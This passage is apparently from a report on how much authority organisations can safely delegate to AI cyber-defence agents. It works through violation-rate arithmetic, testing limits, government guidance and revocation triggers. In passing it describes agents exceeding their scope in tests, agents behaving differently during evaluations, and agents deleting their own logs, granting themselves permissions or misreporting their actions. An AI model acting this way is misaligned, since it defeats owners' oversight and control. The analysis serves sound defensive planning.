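Even so, checking what agents do largely answers the charge of circularity. People can get much of their defense from systems they don't trust if a small program or a reviewer checks each action before it can cause damage. Someone still has to write down what people want, as a specification, a definition of harm or a list of permitted steps. People can do that work slowly and in the open, and its mistakes aren't deliberately concealed, as a deceptive agent's intentions might be. The approach fails for decisions that people can neither specify in advance nor undo afterwards.

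| Defender | What people must trust | What they can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Whoever wrote it | The whole rule, on a copy of the network | Attacks the rule doesn't cover |
| Repair agent with human review | The reviewer | Each patch, before installation | Wrong patches that look right; intrusions that need no software flaw |
| Agent behind a verified gate | The specification, the hardware and the proof checker | Every command | Harmful commands that the specification allows |
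| Agent vetted by a predictor | The predictor's honesty and the definition of harm | Its past predictions against what happened | Errors that the predictor and the agent share |
| Narrow services | The code that connects them | Each service's output | Attacks that don't fit the form; harm from the combination |
| Agent limited to reversible steps | The permission system and the choice of steps | The list of steps and the record of their use | Harm done before the reversal; attacks that need a stronger response |
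| Agent with broad authority | Its goals and its judgment | Its actions, afterwards | The alignment problem in full |

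## Working out how much authority to delegate

An owner who has chosen a defender and put checks around it still has to decide which actions the defender may take without asking. To help decide, the owner can calculate how often the defender could exceed its authority before the harm outweighed the benefit of its speed.

### When delegation pays

Let $A$ be the number of attacks a year in which acting without approval changes the outcome. (An attack that an analyst would have stopped in time doesn't count, and neither does one that is over before the alert.) Let $L$ be the loss avoided in each of them. Let $N$ be the number of activations a year, meaning occasions on which the defender acts on its own judgment. Finally, let $v$ be the share of activations in which it commits a scope violation, and $H$ the average damage a violation does. Delegation pays on average if

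$$A L > N v H, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad v < \frac{A L}{N H}.$$

A hypothetical company faces four such attacks a year. Each costs it $5 million if the response waits for a person and $1 million if it doesn't, so delegation saves $16 million a year. The defender activates 2,000 times a year, and each violation does $2 million of damage. Delegation therefore pays if violations occur in fewer than 0.4 percent of activations.

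At exactly 0.4 percent, the company breaks even with eight violations a year. Few boards would accept eight incidents like the attack on the dental clinic just to break even, so a sensible company would aim well below the limit.

### Why activations far outnumber attacks

Defenders respond to alarms, most of which are false, at least in the loose sense that no attack is succeeding. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing center. The center's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01 percent of which involved successful attacks. At least 27 percent came from failed attempts. Another 49 percent were correct but harmless, such as warnings about an outdated version of Java that an organization keeps because its older systems need it.

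The 0.01 percent figure overstates how common attacks were, because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into one of the center's servers and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords, which produced about 1,100 alerts. Over the four years the center had 11 successful attacks and more than 115 million alerts, or over ten million alerts per attack. Its network is unusually open to outside researchers, and Yang and colleagues don't expect their figures to hold everywhere.

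The hypothetical company's 2,000 activations a year average five or six a day, so the example assumes that something has already filtered out nearly all the alerts. There are still 500 activations for every attack that matters, and a violation could occur during any of them.

Owners have some control over this number. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that analysts' workload rises significantly when detection rules match a general characteristic of malicious behavior. Such rules are used because they are thought to catch more attacks. A company could trigger its defender with narrower rules and accept that it will miss some attacks. It would miss some anyway, since network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 attacks at the supercomputing center.

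The table varies the example, one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Yearly benefit | Violation rate must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | 0.4% |
| Each needless activation costs $5,000 in lost work | $6 million | 0.15% |
| The alternative is a night shift that costs $1 million and saves $12 million | $5 million | 0.125% |
| A narrower trigger gives 200 activations but misses one attack in four | $12 million | 3% |

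In the second row the defender stays within its authority, but its false alarms cancel most of the benefit. If each needless activation cost a little over $8,000, delegation would lose money even with a perfectly obedient defender. The third row shows why delegation should be compared with the best alternative rather than with the present arrangement. The narrower trigger helps the company more than any plausible improvement in the model would, because it removes nine-tenths of the situations in which a violation could occur and keeps three-quarters of the benefit.

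### Comparison with the July 2026 tests

Agents committed scope violations in 10 of the 122 runs at AISI in July 2026, or 8.2 percent. That is about twenty times the company's limit. If the company's defender committed violations at this rate, it would commit 164 a year and do $328 million of damage while saving $16 million.

But the two rates aren't directly comparable. AISI's agents were attacking rather than defending, some safeguards were off, some runs used a faulty prompt, and the runs weren't independent. The tests did no known harm, so they also don't show how much damage to expect. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

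The unit of counting matters at least as much. A run was a long attempt to take over a network, whereas an activation might be one decision about one server. If each run contained a hundred such decisions, all independent, a rate of 8.2 percent per run would be about 0.09 percent per decision, well within the company's limit. Anyone who quotes a violation rate should therefore state the unit, and a company should count its own tests in the same unit as its activations.

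Some differences make the test look worse than real use, but at least one may make it look better. A defender in real use faces an opponent who wants it to misbehave, and AISI's agents faced no such opponent.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even 122 clean runs would not have shown a rate below 0.4 percent. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ with 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

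$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 122 clean runs show only that the rate is below about 2.5 percent. To show that it is below 0.4 percent, the company needs about 750 clean runs. If one run has a violation, the company needs about 1,200 runs in total, with no second violation.

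Now suppose the defender can send commands to the control systems of a national power grid, where a violation would do $10 billion of damage. With everything else unchanged, the violation rate has to be below about 1 in 1.25 million, and showing that takes about 3.75 million trials without a violation.

| Damage per violation | Rate must stay below | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at 2,000 a year |
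|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 4% | 75 | two weeks |
| $2 million | 0.4% | 750 | four and a half months |
| $200 million | 0.004% | 75,000 | 37 years |
| $10 billion | 0.00008% | 3.75 million | 1,875 years |

Real violations vary in how much damage they do, and rare, severe ones can dominate the average. Suppose a defender violates its scope in only 0.1 percent of activations, and one in a thousand of those violations causes $10 billion in damage. The company should then expect $20 million a year in damage from these severe violations alone, which is more than delegation saves. A low overall violation rate is therefore reassuring only if something also limits how much damage a single violation can do.

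The owner may also have the wrong incentives. If a violation would cause $10 billion in losses, a company worth $1 billion can bear only a tenth of them, and other people would bear the rest. If the company counts only its own losses, it will accept a violation rate ten times higher than it should. This is a good reason for a regulator, or at least an insurer, to check the calculation whenever a defender's mistakes could harm people other than its owner.

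### What testing can settle

The company with the $2 million violations can manage 750 trials. It can run some in simulation and collect the rest from live alerts, with a person approving each action. If it misjudges the rate somewhat, it loses money, notices and takes back the authority.

The main obstacle to testing in the power-grid case is the variety of scenarios rather than the number of runs. If a simulated activation took ten minutes and the operator ran a thousand at a time, it would finish 3.75 million in 26 days. But repeating a thousand scenarios 3,750 times each would still test only those thousand, and the violation that matters may happen in one nobody thought to simulate. Live alerts would be more varied, but they would take centuries to collect, and the first failure might be the disaster itself.

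Both calculations also assume that the defender behaves the same way in trials as in real use. If it recognizes tests and behaves better in them, clean trials don't establish the 0.4 percent figure or the smaller one, whether there are 750 of them or 3.75 million. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents may change their behavior during evaluations. It adds that current test methods only partly capture real conditions, and that such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

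This problem does far less harm when the stakes are low, because live use soon shows whether the defender behaves as it did in trials. If a defender behaved well in 750 trials and then committed violations in 2 percent of live activations, it would commit about three in the first month, and the company would lose about $6 million. A grid operator can't risk finding out this way, so it has to rely on a check that makes the worst actions impossible, or on confidence in the defender's goals that doesn't come from counting clean trials. If it has neither, it should keep a person in charge of those actions and accept the delay.

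### What official guidance allows

The five countries' joint guidance tells organizations to use agents built on language models only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It calls for a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, including system resets and the deletion of critical records, and for the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Read literally, the guidance rules out an adaptive defender that can disconnect a hospital's records.

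The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), which is specifically about security work, allows somewhat more delegation. Organizations may let AI act alone if the actions are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". AI can also carry out several playbooks (written procedures for responding to known types of incident) at machine speed when several incidents happen at once. In uncertain cases, AI should only propose a response for people to review.

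The same document recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a server changes its state, even though the change is reversible and an administrator may have approved it in advance. The agency presumably means lasting changes, but a company that follows this advice should decide before the first alert whether isolating a server requires a person's approval each time.

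Under this guidance, an agent can act quickly where someone has already written down what to do, but it must refer unfamiliar cases to a person, even though those are the cases for which people wanted an adaptive defender. Some fast, novel attacks will therefore succeed. Accepting that risk seems right for most organizations until they have better evidence about their agents.

Britain's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after the summer's incidents, and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the advice distinguishes agents whose actions people approve beforehand, agents that people watch and can interrupt, and agents that run without human review. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends both human oversight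 and technical limits. It also suggests running agents during office hours at first, and at night or on weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

Office hours are a sensible time to experiment with delegation, but delegation helps least then because a person can approve responses fastest. An agent's daytime record also may not predict how it behaves at three in the morning, when normal network activity is different and nobody is around to answer questions.

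After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It lists "strong model alignment" among the things that should keep an agent within its authorized functions. That is reasonable, but the notice doesn't explain how a buyer can tell whether a model is strongly aligned.

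### What organizations permit

There is little independent evidence of how much authority organizations give these agents. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of using frontier models in its own cyber defense, reports that teams scanning code kept a human expert involved "on anything that mattered". The agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them. These teams were looking for flaws rather than fighting intruders, so they had time to wait for the expert.

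Automatic blocking without approval is older and simpler. Yang and colleagues describe a router that the supercomputing center has had since 2020, which handles some alerts by itself, for example by blocking the internet address involved. British plans for a national "Cyber Shield" include automatically blocking known malicious domains and networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Both are close to fixed rules, and wrongly blocking one address usually does little damage.

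### Granting authority in stages

A company can let its defender earn authority gradually, and collect most of the evidence before a mistake can cost much.

1. At first the defender only recommends. An analyst decides, and the company records every proposal that would have exceeded the defender's scope, along with any attempt to act without approval. In the example, the first 750 activations take four and a half months. The alerts are real, so this is better evidence than a simulation, although the defender may behave differently when it knows that a person will check.
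2. The defender then announces an action and carries it out after a few minutes unless someone objects. This veto window is useful only if someone is watching. At an hour when nobody is, the defender has full authority with a short delay.
3. Next, it acts alone on low-cost matters, such as isolating one staff laptop for ten minutes. The company should put a figure on the worst a violation could do at this stage, including what the defender could do by misusing the credentials it needs for the job.
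4. The company widens the authority one kind of action at a time. Each kind needs its own estimate of the damage and its own record, since a thousand sound decisions about laptops are weak evidence about the payroll server. Working at night counts as a widening too.

For some actions, as for the power grid, the required record is impossible to obtain. The company should keep these actions at the first stage permanently or use a fixed rule for them, however well the defender performs on other actions.

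### When to take authority back

The company should judge each violation by its kind as well as adding it to the count. One violation in 2,000 activations is a rate of 0.05 percent, which by itself is no reason to stop. If the defender isolated the wrong one of two similarly named servers, it probably made a mistake, and the company can fix the names. But a defender that deletes part of a log has shown that it will act against its owner's ability to check on it, which means the rare and terrible violations are more likely than the record suggested.

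Some signs should end the defender's authority immediately, pending an investigation:

- It alters or deletes records of its own actions, or tries to.
- It gives itself new permissions, or asks for approval and goes ahead without it.
- Its account of what it did doesn't match logs that it can't change.
- Staff can't stop it at once in a drill. The NCSC points out that halting an agent may also require cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model, Turner reports.

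Others call for less authority and a fresh set of trials:

- The developer updates the model, or the company changes the defender's tools or instructions. The old record then describes a different system.
- Activations rise. If they double while the number of attacks stays the same, the tolerable violation rate halves.
- The network changes so that a familiar action can do more damage, for instance because a hospital ward now depends on a server that used to hold only archives.
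- Analysts approve nearly every proposal within seconds. They have probably stopped reading, and the clean record from the first stage may mean only that nobody noticed the violations.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend making some of this automatic, so that an agent loses permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. This is good advice, but an attacker could exploit it by planting text that provokes odd behavior, getting the defender suspended just before the real attack. The company therefore needs fixed rules and an on-call analyst ready to take over immediately, and it should rehearse the handover with the defender switched off.
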